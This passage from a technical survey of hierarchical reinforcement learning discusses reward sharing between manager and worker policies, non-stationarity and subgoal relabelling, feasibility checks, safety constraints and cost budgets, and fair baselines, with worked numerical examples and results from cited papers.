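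A system can also learn the additional reward. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, train a flat agent, with no manager, on the task reward plus a weighted learned reward. After each policy update, their algorithm estimates how a different learned reward would have changed that update, then adjusts the learned reward to increase only the task return. This improved results on most, but not all, of the tasks they tried. The designer still has to choose the weight.

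### Director with and without the task reward

Director's worker normally receives only the subgoal reward. Hafner and colleagues chose this design to show that the manager and worker could succeed together, but they found that adding the task reward improved performance further.

Hafner and colleagues compared Director with and without task reward for the worker on Atari games, robot control from images and other standard tasks. In the version with task reward, subgoal returns had a weight of 1 and task returns a weight of 0.5. The version without it learned successfully on a wide range of tasks, and Hafner and colleagues describe the task reward as "not as important as expected". But adding it closed the remaining gap to DreamerV2, the flat agent with the same type of world model. On 55 Atari games, Director with task reward had a higher median score than DreamerV2.

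These tasks typically need no long-term planning, so they suit a worker that learns directly from the task reward. A worker that had learned to play without relying much on its goals would probably also match the flat agent. The higher median score suggests that the manager contributed, but it isn't conclusive.

Director's advantage over flat agents was largest when rewards were rare. Besides the mazes, Hafner and colleagues built a task in which the agent had to step on coloured pads in the right order and was rewarded only for completing the sequence. Director learned the task with up to six pads, while a flat agent with an exploration bonus struggled with five and failed completely with six.

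Hiding the task reward from the worker doesn't always keep it out of the worker's goals. In Pong, Director's manager set images with a higher score on the display as goals, and the worker reached them by beating its opponent. If the goal space includes the score, the manager can directly set goals that require earning task reward.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Manenti and Iannelli, 2025) tested a mixed reward in a small grid maze. The worker earned a reward for reaching the tile the manager chose, plus the task reward multiplied by a weight ζ. Giving the worker some task reward made learning converge faster.

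They also prove that, under certain conditions, both levels' Q-values converge for any bounded worker reward. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither level can improve its own return by changing its policy alone. The agent may still do poorly on the task, because the theorem also covers badly chosen subgoal rewards, and the policy that is best for the worker's own reward may then be poor for the task.

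Other recent results suggest that the worker needs frequent, informative feedback, whatever its source. In *Select-to-Act* (2026), the manager chooses language guidance for the worker, and a learned model provides rewards for both. Giving the manager the environment's reward instead made little difference. Removing the learned rewards from both levels greatly lowered the win rate, which the paper attributes to the worker being unable to learn from rare rewards. Because the learned reward doesn't depend on the manager's guidance, these results support dense rewards but don't show that rewarding the worker for following that guidance helps.

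*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air-Ground Delivery in Urban System* (2026) likewise reports noisy updates when several workers share only a global reward.

*Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* found that sharing one value function between both levels worked better than using a separate one for each. Both levels use this function to estimate distance, but the manager is trained on progress towards the final goal and the worker only on progress towards the subgoal.

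### Conditions that favour each choice

Reward hiding makes the most sense when task rewards are rare or far away, when the worker can't see what they depend on, or when it will have to serve many tasks. Zheng and colleagues note that hierarchical systems typically do worse on early tasks, while the manager is still learning, and better on later ones. A designer with only one task may never make up for the worse early performance. Hiding also requires a subgoal reward that measures the right thing, because the worker has no other information it could use to correct errors in that reward.

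Sharing the task reward is more attractive for a single task with frequent rewards, especially if the manager's goals leave out important details. The worker should be able to observe what earns the reward, and taking a nearby reward shouldn't often make the agent miss a larger one later. If the worker shares the reward, the designer has to tune α for each task and can't take a good score as evidence that the manager is useful.

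Advantage-based rewards suit cases where the agent already has some working skills and distance to a subgoal can't be measured reliably. In Li and colleagues' maze, the robot had no access to its coordinates. HAC and HIRO, which both use distance to a subgoal, did no better there than a flat agent.

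## Training a manager while its worker is still learning

The worker's response to a given subgoal changes as it learns, whichever reward it gets. In most of the systems described so far, the manager and the worker train at the same time, so the manager has to learn the effects of its subgoals while those effects keep changing. Researchers call this problem *non-stationarity*.

Suppose a robot's worker can so far move only 3 units in one manager period. Whether the manager sets a subgoal 6 or 10 units away, the robot moves 3 units and the task reward is the same, so the manager learns nothing about the difference between the two subgoals. Failures also create a credit assignment problem, because the reward doesn't distinguish a bad subgoal from a good one that the worker couldn't reach.

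Later in training, the worker can move 8 units. A request for 6 now takes the robot to 6, but the stored experience still contains the record "asked for 6, got 3". Many algorithms train on old records so that they need less new experience, and this record is now wrong about what the manager's request does.

The same subgoal can also have different results when the worker's policy stays fixed. Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017) point out in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* that a worker has to explore, usually by adding random noise to its actions, and that this noise affects where it ends up.

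Kreidieh and colleagues measure non-stationarity as the largest change, after one update of the worker, in the probability of where a subgoal leads. They call this change d and prove that:

d ≤ √(2cε) (b√p / f)²ᶜ

Here c is the manager period, ε limits how much the worker's policy can change in one update, p is the highest probability of any transition, and b and f are the highest and lowest probabilities of any action. Smaller changes to the worker therefore tighten the bound on how much the manager's problem can change, but the bound is very loose. With c = 10, p = 1 and b twice as large as f, the second factor is about a million. Since d can't exceed 1, the bound is uninformative unless ε is below about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴.

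### Relabelling old subgoals

HIRO keeps old records but changes the subgoal in them. For each record, it looks for the subgoal that would make the current worker most likely to take the actions that the old worker took. It scores each candidate g by:

−½ Σ ‖aᵢ − μ(sᵢ, gᵢ)‖²

Here aᵢ is the action stored for step i, μ is the action the current worker would choose without noise, and gᵢ is what remains of the candidate subgoal at that step. Suppose an action is a distance to move, and the old worker moved 0.3 units at each of ten steps when the manager's subgoal was to move 6 units. The current worker would move 0.6 units per step with a subgoal of 6 and 0.3 with a subgoal of 3. The subgoal of 6 scores −0.45 and the subgoal of 3 scores 0, so the subgoal in the record is changed from 6 to 3, which matches the distance the old worker moved.

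HIRO compares only ten candidates. They are the original subgoal, the change of state that actually happened, and eight random variations on that change.

This corrects outdated records, but it doesn't solve the credit problem. If the worker still moves 0.3 units per step whether the manager sets a subgoal of 3, 6 or 10 units, all three subgoals fit its actions equally well. Levy and colleagues argue that HIRO's manager may therefore be unable to learn a meaningful policy until the worker converges.

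The repair is also approximate, because there may be no subgoal that would make the current worker repeat the old actions. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) points out that the current worker may then not pass through the stored states, and that the errors build up over the period. It proposes using a learned model of the environment to simulate where the current worker would go.

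*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* also considers weighting each record instead of changing its subgoal. The weight is the probability of the stored actions under the current worker divided by their probability under the old one. This is correct on average, but small differences in the probability of each action multiply over the period. Over ten actions, the weight is 9.3 if the current worker is 1.25 times as likely to take each action, and 0.11 if it is 0.8 times as likely. A few records then dominate training, and this weighting did not work well in practice.

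The tests of HIRO used a simulated four-legged robot, or "ant", on four tasks:

- *Ant Gather:* collect apples for a reward of 1 each and avoid bombs, which cost 1 each.
- *Ant Maze:* walk through a U-shaped corridor to the far end.
- *Ant Push:* reach a target behind a movable block. Walking straight ahead pushes the block into the way, so the robot has to go round it and push it aside.
- *Ant Fall:* push a block into a chasm and walk across it to the target.

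HIRO succeeded in 99 per cent of attempts at Ant Maze, 92 per cent at Ant Push and 66 per cent at Ant Fall. On these three tasks, the manager received a reward at every step based on its distance from the target, and success meant ending the episode within 5 units of it. On Ant Gather, HIRO's average score was 3.02, with a standard error of 1.49. All these results are averages over ten random seeds, using the best policy from each run of 10 million steps. A flat policy made almost no progress on these tasks.

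Relabelling accounts for only part of this success. The hierarchy still did quite well without it, and relabelling clearly helped mainly on Ant Push and Ant Fall.

In another variant, the worker trained for 2 million steps on random subgoals and then stayed fixed while the manager learned. This removes the non-stationarity caused by a changing worker. This variant gave the best results on Ant Gather, which suggests that HIRO's correction is imperfect, but it did worse on the harder navigation tasks. According to the paper, those tasks need different movements at different stages, so the worker must keep learning as the robot reaches new places.

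### Learning from hindsight and testing subgoals

HAC trains the manager as if its worker were already perfect. If the manager asks for 6 and the worker reaches 3, HAC stores "asked for 3, got 3", even if the current worker would miss 3 when asked for it. A perfect worker would have reached 3 if asked to, so the record stays true as the worker improves. The manager's reward is 0 if the new state meets the overall goal and −1 otherwise. This reward can't depend on the route, because a perfect worker might have taken a different one. HAC therefore suits tasks about reaching a state better than tasks like Ant Gather, where the route determines how many apples the robot collects.

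With hindsight alone, the manager's records contain only subgoals that the worker reached, so a request for 10 never appears in them. The network then has no data to correct a high Q-value for that request, and the manager may start to choose it.

HAC fills this gap by testing 30 per cent of the manager's subgoals. During a test, the worker follows its current policy without exploration noise. If it misses the subgoal, HAC stores an extra record that gives the manager a reward of −H for the original request, where H is the maximum number of actions allowed for a subgoal. This is the lowest Q-value the system permits. The record leaves out everything that happens afterwards, so the penalty doesn't depend on later changes in the worker.

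If a subgoal is always out of reach, its records are all penalties of −H, so its Q-value falls towards −H. A subgoal that a better worker could reach has a mixture of penalties and ordinary hindsight records. If H is 10, the hindsight value is −4 and a tenth of the records are penalties, the average is −4.6. An equally good subgoal that the worker can already reach would be valued at −4, so the manager will slightly prefer it, without ruling out the harder one.

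Levy and colleagues tested the method on grid worlds, with 50 trials per task, and on four simulated control tasks, with at least 7 trials each. The control tasks were swinging up a pendulum, moving a robot arm to a target, and walking a four-legged robot to a target in an open space or through four rooms. Agents with three levels did better than agents with two on every task, and both did better than flat agents.

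Whenever Levy and colleagues removed the tests from a three-level agent, it set subgoals that the level below could not reach in H actions. These subgoals had high Q-values.

Penalising every missed subgoal, including those missed while the worker was exploring, also did significantly worse than the standard method. Distant subgoals are easier to miss when the worker adds noise to its actions, so this rule favours nearby ones. Levy and colleagues think this probably made the manager too cautious, so it had to learn longer sequences of subgoals.

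HAC with two levels also clearly beat HIRO on the pendulum, the robot arm and the open-space walking task. But HIRO doesn't use hindsight to learn about alternative goals at either level, which is a large disadvantage when rewards are rare, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how each method handles a changing worker. Kreidieh and colleagues later gave HAC the same underlying learning algorithm and distance reward as the other systems they tested. HAC failed to learn their football-dribbling task, which HIRO learned slowly.

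### Keeping subgoals within reach

Another way to deal with requests for 6 and 10 is to stop the manager from making them while the worker can move only 3 units. In *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2020) restrict subgoals to states that the agent can reach within k steps. They prove that this doesn't exclude the best hierarchical policy in a deterministic environment, where an action in a given state always has the same result, because many subgoals lead to the same behaviour. If a request for 10 takes the robot to 3, the manager can get the same movement by asking for 3.

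HRAC has to learn which states are within k steps of each other. *Adjacency constraint for efficient hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2021) describes a table for this, with a row and a column for every state the agent has explored. An entry is 1 if the two states are that close and 0 otherwise. Entries for a new state start at 0, and the table combines information from all the policies the agent has used during training.

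A neural network ψ then learns to place states with an entry of 1 close together and other states far apart. This lets the system make estimates for states that are not in the table. *HG2P* (2024) gives the resulting measure for the current state x and a subgoal y, both expressed in the goal space:

max(‖ψ(x) − ψ(y)‖ − ζ, 0)

If the threshold ζ is 1, a subgoal at a distance of 1.4 gets a penalty of 0.4, and one at 0.7 gets none. The distances are in the network's own space, where a point just behind a wall can be far away.

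The restriction also makes the worker's job easier, since it only has to reach nearby subgoals reliably. HIRO's tests included a variant that trained the worker on randomly chosen goals as well as the manager's. This variant learned faster at first but soon stopped improving, possibly because the worker had to learn to reach almost any goal.

Zhang and colleagues report that the constraint improved existing hierarchical methods in both deterministic and random environments, although their proof covers only the deterministic case. The table also biases the manager toward closer subgoals. Until some version of the worker has covered 8 units within k steps, the table doesn't record such a move as possible, so the penalty discourages the manager from setting a subgoal that far away.

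### Targets that cannot be reached at all

An untrained worker may eventually learn to meet a request for 10 units, but some targets are impossible for any worker. This is especially likely when a generative model proposes the target, because it can produce a plausible description of a state that doesn't exist. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) study planning agents with this problem in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*. They find that acting on such targets can lead to what they call delusional behavior.

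*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes permanently unreachable states from temporarily unreachable ones. In Ant Push, for instance, a position inside a fixed wall can never be reached. The final target is reachable at the start, but it becomes unreachable for the rest of the episode if the robot jams the block in the passage. A filter that checks only whether a state can exist would still accept the target after the passage is blocked.

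Zhao and colleagues add a separate network, a feasibility evaluator, that rejects targets it predicts are impossible. It learns from the agent's experience and the targets that the generator proposes, and requires no changes to the agent or the generator. It needs the proposed targets because records of states the agent reached contain no examples of impossible ones, which is also why HAC tests subgoals. The design also relabels past experience with other targets, and predicts a range of outcomes instead of a single average.

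In controlled experiments, the evaluator significantly reduced delusional behaviour and improved the performance of several existing agents. However, a feasibility check can only remove infeasible targets, so the manager still has to find one that helps with the task.

### Adding the worker's return to the manager's objective

Kreidieh and colleagues address the credit problem directly by having the manager maximise:

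task return + λ × worker's return

If the robot ends up at 3 whether the manager requests 6 or 10, it is 3 units short of the first subgoal and 7 units short of the second, so a distance reward gives the worker a lower return for the request for 10. The weight λ sets how much this difference counts.

During training, gradients from the worker's reward and value estimates pass back through the subgoal to the manager. FeUdal Networks blocks gradients from the worker because they could turn goals into arbitrary signals. That is less likely here because the goals are changes in observed quantities, such as position, and the worker's reward measures the distance to them.

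Each method was run with ten random seeds. On Ant Gather, the cooperative version's best average return was 4.10 ± 0.18, compared with 3.04 ± 0.54 for the same hierarchy with λ = 0. On a traffic task, where one policy controls several automated cars to smooth out congestion, the corresponding returns were 4,546 ± 431 and 3,852 ± 200. Both versions did about equally well on the easiest target in Ant Maze, but the cooperative version learned the harder ones several hundred thousand steps sooner. It also learned the football task in half as many steps as HIRO.

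### When achievable subgoals are too easy

A manager that earns reward for achievable subgoals has a reason to ask for less. Suppose that the worker moves up to 0.3 units per step for ten steps and stops when it reaches its subgoal, and that each unit of progress is worth ⅓ to the task. With HIRO's distance reward and no discounting, the manager's total for each request is:

| Request | Distance covered | Task reward | Worker's return | Total, λ = 0.01 | Total, λ = 0.06 | Total, λ = 0.5 |
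|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 | 0.47 | 0.32 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | −13.5 | 0.87 | 0.19 | −5.75 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | −43.5 | 0.57 | −1.61 | −20.75 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | −83.5 | 0.17 | −4.01 | −40.75 |

With λ = 0.01, the best of these subgoals is 3, which is exactly what the worker can do. With λ = 0.06, the manager does better by setting a subgoal of 1.5, and with λ = 0.5 it does best by setting one of a single step. At λ = 0.5 the worker reaches every subgoal, but the robot covers only a tenth of the distance it could.

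HRAC's penalty has less of this effect because it is zero for every subgoal inside the permitted region. The manager doesn't reduce its penalty by setting a subgoal of 1 unit instead of 3 if both are inside that region.

Kreidieh and colleagues varied λ on Ant Gather. Small values raised the worker's return without noticeably changing performance on the task. Somewhat larger values slowed learning at first but improved the final results. The largest values slowed training further or stopped it. In the main experiments they used values between 0.005 and 0.02, depending on the task.

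Kreidieh and colleagues attribute the failure to the worker's gradients overwhelming the manager's training. The results don't show that the manager had switched to trivial subgoals. That switch should have raised the worker's return, but the return was not much higher with the largest values of λ than with the value that worked best. The distance to the subgoals would be a more direct test, but the paper doesn't report it.

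### Penalising unpredictable results

A subgoal can be within reach and still be a poor choice if the result is unpredictable. *S3* contrasts a narrow doorway, which the worker may or may not get through, with a hallway junction, which it will almost certainly reach. The method, published in 2026 and also called S3, extends HRAC with a preference for predictable results.

A network learns from past experience to predict where the worker will be at the end of the manager period, given its current state and subgoal. It predicts several possible outcomes, each with a probability and a variance. If the robot is equally likely to end up near +2 or −2, with a variance of 0.1 around each position, the total variance is 4.1. Predicting only the average position would put the robot at 0, where it will probably never be.

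The manager's extra reward is:

β × (variance for the previous subgoal − variance for the current one)

The manager loses reward when it moves from a predictable subgoal to an unpredictable one, and gets it back when it returns to a predictable one. This is a form of potential-based shaping, so these losses and gains mostly cancel over an episode and shouldn't give the manager a lasting reason to choose predictable but useless subgoals. The cancellation isn't exact in practice, because the predictions change during training and the published algorithm leaves out the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, that omission would leave about 1 per cent of each penalty in place.

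The prediction network is also affected by non-stationarity, because its data include records from earlier versions of the worker. Suppose a request for 6 led to 3 in half the records, which are old, and to 6 in the other half, which are new. The network will predict a variance of 2.25, even if the current worker reaches 6 every time. *S3* acknowledges that training this network alongside the two policies could add to the instability, but argues that the worker's gradual improvement helps the network learn.

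These are the average success rates, in per cent with standard errors, after 5 million steps with five random seeds:

| Task | S3 | HIRO | HRAC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ant Fall | 37.4 ± 5.4 | 5.9 ± 5.9 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Ant Push | 18.6 ± 10.7 | 13.4 ± 10.1 | 18.0 ± 18.0 |
| Ant Maze | 82.7 ± 2.4 | 79.0 ± 6.7 | 83.2 ± 3.9 |

The only clear advantage is on Ant Fall, where a small error in placing the block can make the task impossible. On Ant Push, the differences are much smaller than the statistical errors. HRAC's result there would be the same if one run succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts and the other four never succeeded.

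HIRO's scores are also far below those in its original tests, which ran for twice as long and used the best policy from each run. Implementation can matter too. Kreidieh and colleagues' version of HIRO did much better on Ant Gather than the original, and they could not identify why. Rankings from separate papers are therefore unreliable.

S3 could encourage trivial subgoals, because standing still is often the most predictable result. *S3* checks for this on Ant Push by plotting where the worker ends up at three points in training. The positions moved closer to the subgoal over time, and fewer of them fell in the area from which the robot could jam the block, so the worker had not settled into making negligible movements. This evidence comes from a few plots of one task, but the success rate on Ant Fall supports the same conclusion, because a robot that stays near its starting point can't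 cross the chasm.

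## Placing safety constraints on the manager, the worker or both

The worker can damage the robot on the way to a subgoal even if that subgoal is reachable, predictable and useful for the task. To prevent this, a designer can place safety constraints on the manager's choice of subgoals, the worker's actions or both.

### Limiting cost as well as maximising reward

A *constrained decision problem* has a cost as well as a reward. For example, the environment might return a cost of 1 for every step a robot spends too close to a wall. If J(π) is the expected return of policy π and J_c(π) is its expected total cost over an episode, the problem is:

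maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

The designer chooses the limit d instead of deciding how much reward a collision is worth, but the limit applies only to the average cost per episode. If d is 1, an agent with no cost in 95 of 100 episodes and a cost of 20 in each of the other five is within the limit. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy can meet such a budget and still take isolated unsafe actions. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that any limit above zero allows some violations.

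A stricter rule limits the average cost of the worst episodes, a measure called conditional value at risk. In this example, the worst 10 per cent of episodes have an average cost of 10, so the agent would exceed a limit of 1.

### Penalties and filters

The *penalty-multiplier* method, also called the Lagrangian method, trains the agent to maximise J(π) − λJ_c(π) and adjusts λ during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η[J_c(π) − d])

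Here η sets how fast the penalty changes. With a limit of 25 and η = 0.01, an average cost of 35 raises λ by 0.1, and an average cost of 20 lowers it by 0.05. Because the penalty grows only while the agent is over the limit, the method tends to allow violations early in training.

The multiplier can also be hard to tune. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) tried 16 settings in a simulated town where the agent had to reach a goal without entering a military zone or hitting pedestrians. With a limit of zero and the slowest-changing multiplier, the agent learned the task and reached a final return of 0.61, but committed 817 violations during training. With the fastest-changing multiplier, it committed 206 violations and ended with a return of zero.

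A *filter*, or shield, checks actions before the agent takes them. The toolkit in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a model of the environment to calculate the risk of every action in every state. At each training step, it blocks the actions that are too risky.

Some filters only make risky actions less likely. They multiply the policy's probability for each action by the estimated probability that the action is safe, then rescale the results to add up to 1. For example, if a policy chooses between two actions with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and their estimated probabilities of being safe are 0.1 and 0.9, the filtered probabilities are about 0.31 and 0.69.

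Another approach uses a *control barrier function*, which gives each state a safety margin and limits how quickly an action can reduce it. *Certificated Actor-Critic* (2025) uses the result that an action within this limit always leads from one safe state to another. From the first step of training, filters can therefore prevent safety violations, but only if they use correct rules or a correct model of the environment.

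### Constraining the manager

The simplest constraint on a manager allows only subgoals in safe places, but it doesn't control the path the worker takes between them. Suppose each step has an independent 1 per cent chance of a violation. The chance of at least one violation is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent, during a ten-step subgoal, and 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent, over 20 such subgoals, even though every endpoint is safe. To keep the risk for the whole task below 5 per cent, the chance per step would have to be below about 0.026 per cent.

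Real violations are often not independent, since a robot that is too close to a wall at one step will probably still be too close at the next. If violations cluster like this, the chance of at least one is lower than it would be for independent violations with the same average rate.

A manager that checks only whether a subgoal is safe can also choose one behind an obstacle, leaving the worker to find a long way round. Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026) found this with ITES, a system based on HRAC, in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. They therefore added an estimate of the total cost from the choice of subgoal to the end of the episode.

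Ascari and colleagues' manager takes account of the path by estimating the probability that a whole option is safe:

P(safe | s, o) = E[p₀ × p₁ × … × p_T₋₁]

Here pₜ is the probability that the action at step t is safe, and T is the number of steps the option lasts. For ten steps at 0.99 each, the product is 0.904, which gives the 9.6 per cent risk above. The system learns these estimates from experience, much as Q-learning learns returns, and uses them to filter the manager's choices.

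In the tests, each option took the agent to the next intersection in one of four directions. On the smaller of two maps, the agent repeated its previous move with a probability of 0.3, whatever action it chose. Filtering options caused 75 per cent fewer violations during training than filtering single actions, and both methods achieved near-optimal returns by the end. On the larger map, the agent that filtered single actions had few violations but never learned to reach the goal.

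Safety violations fell by 98 per cent on the smaller map when the system learned its safety estimates before training the manager. This figure probably leaves out violations from the earlier phase, because the system learns which options are dangerous by carrying them out. Ascari and colleagues also assume correct safety rules, noise-free sensors and a fixed set of options. If the worker were still learning, the estimates could become outdated.

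A manager can also plan the whole route under a cost limit. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2023) do this in *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. They first train a worker to move between nearby points, without any constraint, and learn the distribution of costs for each move. A search algorithm then looks for a series of waypoints, combining these distributions to estimate each route's cost and rejecting any route over the limit. If the estimates are accurate, every route it returns meets the limit.

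After training, 4 to 6 per cent of journeys through a maze with hazards still went over the limit. In another test, each step in a hazard carried a random penalty, and the average penalty for the worst 10 per cent of journeys had to stay below 10. It was 12.1, an excess that Lu and colleagues attribute to approximations in the learned distributions. Overall, 7 per cent of journeys had a penalty above 10, compared with 30.5 per cent for a planner with no constraint. The constrained routes were also slightly shorter, so the constraint had no visible drawback here, although the two planners differed in other ways. These figures exclude violations while the worker was learning.

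### Constraining the worker

A worker that checks every action can keep the path safe even if the manager sets a bad subgoal. In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give each of several simulated robots or drones a fixed controller as its worker. A learned manager sets a nearby position as the subgoal, and the controller starts with a direct movement towards it, then adjusts that movement to avoid collisions. The distance it keeps includes a braking distance of v²/2a, where v is the closing speed and a is the deceleration. At 2 m/s with a deceleration of 4 m/s², the braking distance is half a metre.

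Agents that start safe provably stay safe if the controller acts continuously and certain assumptions hold. The simulation instead advances in discrete steps, and each controller considers only the nearest agents and obstacles. The measured violation rate was below 2 per cent, including during training.

Removing parts of the system shows how a safe worker can stall. In this table, "safe" is the percentage of agents that stayed safe throughout, and "success" is the percentage that also reached their goals:

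| Task | No safety controller or manager: safe / success | Safety controller only: safe / success | Safety controller and learned manager: safe / success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Covering several goals | 32.2 / 32.2 | 97.6 / 49.2 | 99.8 / 87.3 |
| Steering bicycle-like vehicles | 61.0 / 59.2 | 97.2 / 54.7 | 98.6 / 64.7 |
| Flying drones | 74.4 / 40.0 | 99.6 / 42.9 | 99.8 / 93.7 |

With the safety controller alone, almost all agents stayed safe, but many got stuck or took poor routes. On the bicycle task, the controller lowered the success rate. The learned manager raised the success rate on all three tasks by choosing better intermediate positions. Guo and colleagues' method also avoids non-stationarity, because the worker doesn't learn. They note that the method is less suitable for tasks such as handling or carrying objects.

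Choosing subgoals is harder for a manager while its worker is still learning. Suppose the direct route to a subgoal crosses a hazard, and a filter stops the worker at the edge. The manager gets the same task reward as it would if the worker had not yet learned to go further. It should set a subgoal that leads round the hazard if the filter stopped the worker, but a closer subgoal on the same route might be enough if the worker lacked the skill.

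One solution is to tell the manager when the filter intervenes. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a safety layer that replaces the worker's risky actions, and a manager that learns to earn task reward with as few replacements as possible. When the worker fails, eight replacements in ten steps would suggest that the route was dangerous, while none would suggest another cause. But penalising replacements too heavily could again lead the manager to set trivial subgoals.

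The worker's reward can also encourage it to choose safe actions that help with the task. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025) combines barrier functions in the worker with a reward that, much like HAAR's, includes the manager's advantage.

Filtering actions can increase the return. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) uses a filter that simulates one step ahead and rejects actions that would overload a power line. In normal conditions, a policy with the filter kept the grid running for an average of 188 steps out of 200, compared with 164 without it. Its average reward was also about a third higher, since a grid failure ends the episode. After a forced line outage, the filter intervened often with a flat policy but rarely with a hierarchical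 one, which lasted the whole episode. These averages cover only 20 to 30 episodes, and a one-step simulation can miss actions that cause an overload later.

*Safe Option-Critic* (2018) adds a penalty to option-critic, rather than a filter, to discourage options with unpredictable results. It includes a test in a four-rooms grid with a dangerous frozen area. Predictability is only a rough substitute for safety, because an option that causes the same damage every time is perfectly predictable. The designer would still need to include that damage in the reward or limit it with a constraint.

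### Sharing a cost budget between levels

If both levels have cost limits, the limits must be consistent. For example, if the limit for an episode is 25 and the manager sets 20 subgoals, a worker allowed a cost of 5 on each could reach a total of 100. A limit of 1.25 per subgoal keeps the total within 25, but it rules out a narrow passage with a cost of 10, even if the rest of the route has no cost.

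The manager therefore needs to base each subgoal's allowance on the remaining budget. Lu and colleagues point out that the worker must also learn to perform well with any allowance it might receive. They wrote in 2023 that existing methods for constrained reinforcement learning could not meet these requirements, so their system leaves the constraint to the search algorithm.

More recent work offers some of the necessary parts. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) includes the remaining budget in the agent's state and updates it after every step:

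new budget = (old budget − cost) / γ

The remaining budget is divided by γ because the limit applies to discounted costs, which count for less the later they occur. With γ = 0.99, a budget of 25 becomes (25 − 1)/0.99 ≈ 24.2 after a cost of 1. A manager that knows the remaining budget could avoid the narrow passage once the budget was too low.

*Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints* (2025) describes a maintenance planner whose upper level allots a fraction of the budget and whose lower level chooses repairs that fit within it. This guarantees that spending stays within both the annual and the long-term limits. But the planner knows the price of each repair in advance, whereas a robot usually has to estimate how unsafe a route is.

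*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (2023) divides up a required probability of success instead of a cost. If a task has 20 subtasks in sequence and must succeed with a probability of 0.95, each subtask could have a target of 0.9974. If one worker can reach only 0.99, the other 19 each need 0.9978. The system revises the targets when workers fall short and then continues training. The guarantee for the whole task holds only if every worker meets its target.

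The manager's training must also include costs incurred while the worker is acting. ITES adds up the costs during each subgoal and uses the total to train the manager's cost estimate, then applies a multiplier to turn that estimate into a penalty. For the worker, it uses a learned model to predict a state a few steps ahead and penalises actions that seem likely to lead somewhere unsafe. The worker's penalty has a fixed weight, so ITES constrains both levels without dividing a budget between them.

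### A direct comparison of placements

*Safe Policy Exploration Improvement via Subgoals* (2024) found very few studies that combined hierarchies with safety constraints. Gorbov and colleagues compared placing constraints on the manager, the worker or both in a C-shaped maze, where a four-legged robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step too close to a wall. The limit on total cost is 25 for an episode of up to 500 steps.

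Constraining the manager substantially reduced the cost. Constraining the worker as well reduced it further and made the results less variable. According to Gorbov and colleagues, the results varied more when only the manager was constrained because the worker committed violations on the way to safe subgoals, as in the compounding example.

The comparison used only one maze, five runs per version and one type of constraint at each level. The worker's constraint was a penalty based on predictions up to 19 steps ahead, so a filter that blocks unsafe actions might give a different result.

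The full system reached the goal in 88 per cent of attempts, with an average cost of 15.2 ± 17.3. If 17.3 is the standard deviation across the five runs, at least one run must have exceeded the limit of 25, because five values between 0 and 25 with an average of 15.2 can't vary that much. That would contradict Gorbov and colleagues' claim that the system stayed within the limit consistently across runs.

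The constraints had little effect on success in this maze, where HRAC without any safety constraint did about equally well. Three flat methods also had average costs below 25, but mainly because their robots stayed still. Those robots never reached the goal.

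## Checking whether a trained hierarchy works as intended

A hierarchical agent can earn a high return even when its goals contribute nothing. The worker may have learned the task directly from the task reward, or the hierarchy may only have helped the agent explore. A worker can also reach most of its subgoals without bringing the agent closer to finishing the task. To tell these cases apart, a designer can compare the agent with a flat one, hold a goal fixed, change the goals, and record subgoal success separately from task progress.

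### Choosing a fair flat baseline

A flat agent is a fair baseline for a hierarchy only if it has about as many parameters, explores equally well and gets the same rewards, training time and tuning. Otherwise, a mismatch in any of these could explain the difference in performance.

Johnson and Weitzenfeld (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots*, compared option-critic with PPO, a common flat algorithm, in three simulated mazes. In the four-rooms maze, option-critic converged after about 175,000 steps and PPO after 459,000, averaged over five runs each. But PPO's network had 1.3 million parameters, compared with 26,000 for option-critic's. Smaller PPO networks learned more slowly, though even the smallest was 13 times the size of option-critic's. PPO also explored too little to converge until Johnson and Weitzenfeld added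 random actions.

A further test casts doubt on whether long-lasting options explain the gap. Without the term that makes options last longer, the average option lasted 1.03 steps, so the manager chose an option at almost every step. The system converged after about 92,000 steps, faster than with any other setting of that term. In another test, however, forcing options to end at every step slowed learning. Option-critic's average convergence time on this maze, apparently with the same settings, ranged from 113,000 to 175,000 steps across four experiments, so small differences are not reliable.

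### FeUdal Networks against a recurrent baseline

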